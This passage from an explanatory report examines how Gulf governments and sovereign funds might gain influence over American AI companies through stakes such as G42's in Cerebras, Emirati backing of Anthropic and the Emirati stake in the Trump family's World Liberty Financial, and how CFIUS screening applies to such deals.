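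The clearest example is Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips. G42 owned a small stake in it and accounted for 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024. G42's ability to stop buying therefore gave it more influence over Cerebras than its shares did. A government can also apply this kind of pressure without owning shares. Meta hid a Saudi rights group's page from users in the kingdom at the government's request, even though Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes.

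**Self-restraint by managers.** Executives may avoid a subject because they know who their investors are, even if no investor has asked them to. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle 2026) criticizes a May 2026 policy paper in which Anthropic warned at length about repression by China's Communist Party without mentioning that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. That is consistent with self-restraint, but China is the only authoritarian state with leading AI developers of its own, and Anthropic was warning about China before it took Gulf money.

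There is also some evidence the other way. Four months later Anthropic reported that it had linked an influence operation to Emirati government officials, even though MGX had backed Anthropic twice that year. A company afraid of its Emirati shareholders could have left that case out. But one published case can't rule out self-restraint, which mostly consists of not doing things, such as not writing a report.

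### Whether state funds invest for political reasons

Well before the AI boom, economists found some signs of political influence on state-owned investment funds, known as sovereign wealth funds. A 2013 study by Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar found that funds that politicians helped manage were more likely to invest at home, and in industries whose valuations then fell. Funds that used outside managers did better. This pattern looks more like political pressure to support domestic industries than a plan to influence foreign ones.

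In a 2012 paper, April Knill, Bong-Soo Lee and Nathan Mauck found that state funds investing abroad tended to favor countries with which their governments had weaker relations. The funds might have been trying to improve those relations, or simply spreading their risks.

The most relevant result for AI companies comes from Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson, who compared state funds with private investors in 2015. Share prices rose when either kind of investor bought in, but less for state funds. The gap was wider when the fund took a board seat, and when a fund under strict government control bought a larger stake. Shareholders seem to expect political interference to grow with control, which suggests that small stakes without board seats are less of a worry. However, the studies offer little evidence about companies as strategically important as OpenAI.

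A company that accepts money from a private investor in an absolute monarchy may later find that the state has an indirect share in it, as happened with Twitter. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a Saudi billionaire, and his company Kingdom Holding invested $300 million in Twitter in 2011. In 2017 Crown Prince Mohammed had Alwaleed detained for nearly three months in a Riyadh hotel, along with other princes and businessmen. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund bought about 17% of Kingdom Holding in 2022. When Musk bought Twitter later that year, Kingdom Holding kept its shares, then worth about $1.9 billion, and became the second-largest shareholder after him. Musk's xAI took over Twitter, by then called X, in 2025, which gave Kingdom Holding a stake in an AI developer.

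Saudi officials got at Twitter's users through two employees whom the Justice Department later accused of spying. Prosecutors said the officials paid one of them in cash and with a luxury watch. The prince's shares in Twitter do not seem to have been the route, and nobody has shown that his investment helped. Governments could use the same approach to get an AI company's records of private conversations, so a company would probably do more for Gulf dissidents by restricting which employees can read users' chats than by refusing a fund's money.

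### The Emirati stake in the Trump family's crypto company

Influence over an AI company is of limited use to a government that needs Washington's permission to buy chips. Sheikh Tahnoon has also invested in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company belonging to President Trump's family. Four days before Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of the new company through an Abu Dhabi company called Aryam Investment 1, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. The public did not learn of the deal until the Journal reported it a year later. The Journal also reported that two G42 executives had joined World Liberty's five-member board, which is more formal power than any Gulf fund is known to have at a leading AI company.

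That spring, MGX also used USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer puts the buyers' dollars into safe assets and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in use. Two weeks after World Liberty announced MGX's use of the coin, Trump agreed in Abu Dhabi to the framework for chip sales.

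Democrats allege that the Emiratis were buying chip approvals. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July 2026 rule, in which BIS also promised to look favorably on MGX's applications, a "corrupt deal". Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it could be "an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest. When the stake became public, Trump said that he had not known about it and that his sons handled the business.

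No investigator has published evidence that the money affected the decisions, and none has cleared the officials involved. CNBC found nothing in the July rule to suggest that the UAE's dealings with World Liberty influenced it (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). That is weak reassurance, since officials would be unlikely to state such a motive in a regulation. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked World Liberty for documents in February 2026, and Senate Democrats called for hearings in July. As the minority, they could not compel anyone to answer, but from January 2027 they can issue subpoenas.

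The deal's timing and secrecy are good reasons to investigate, as is the White House's reported decision to overrule security warnings from Commerce Department staff. But the administration has also approved chips for governments with no known stake in World Liberty. In November 2025 it approved as many chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain as for G42, and a year later it agreed to authorize far more for Qatar. Qatar is an imperfect comparison because in 2025 it gave the US government a luxury Boeing 747 for the president's use. The UAE's better treatment in July 2026 also followed its help in the war with Iran. Subpoenaed messages about who asked for the change, and when, would be better evidence than any comparison between countries.

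Even if the payments affected policy, a legal challenge might be difficult. The main federal conflict-of-interest law does not apply to the president, and a bribery case requires proof that a payment was made in exchange for an official act. The Constitution forbids federal officials from accepting gifts or payments from foreign states without Congress's consent, but the lawsuits over Trump's first-term businesses ended without a Supreme Court ruling on what that ban covers.

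### How the United States screens foreign investors

The treasury secretary chairs CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investments for security risks. It can examine any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. Since a 2018 law, it can also examine a smaller stake in a company that has critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets any of the following:

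- a seat on the board, or the right to send an observer
- access to technical information that is not public
- a part in important decisions about the technology or data

CFIUS can require changes to a deal, such as limits on the investor's access, and the president can block it. An investment that is "purely financial", in Amodei's phrase, would usually fall outside these rules, so they don't address the soft power he was worried about.

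A CFIUS review of G42's investment in the chipmaker Cerebras delayed the company's plans to go public. The two companies changed the terms so that G42 would get only nonvoting shares, and Cerebras said in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the deal. G42 was still by far Cerebras's largest customer. CFIUS reviews ownership and has no general power over sales contracts or where an American company chooses to build.

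The legal purpose of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is national security, so it does not ask how an investor's government treats its own people. It also keeps its cases confidential, so rights groups usually can't learn what it required of a Gulf fund.

CFIUS is also poorly placed to deal with World Liberty, because the president appoints the committee's members and would make the final decision about a company from which his family profits. Warren and Senator Andy Kim asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in February 2026 to consider whether CFIUS should review the Emirati stake in the company.

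Anthropic's public listing leaves CFIUS with even less to review. Any Gulf fund can now buy the company's shares on the Nasdaq, and the committee generally cannot review a truly passive purchase of 10% or less as a takeover.
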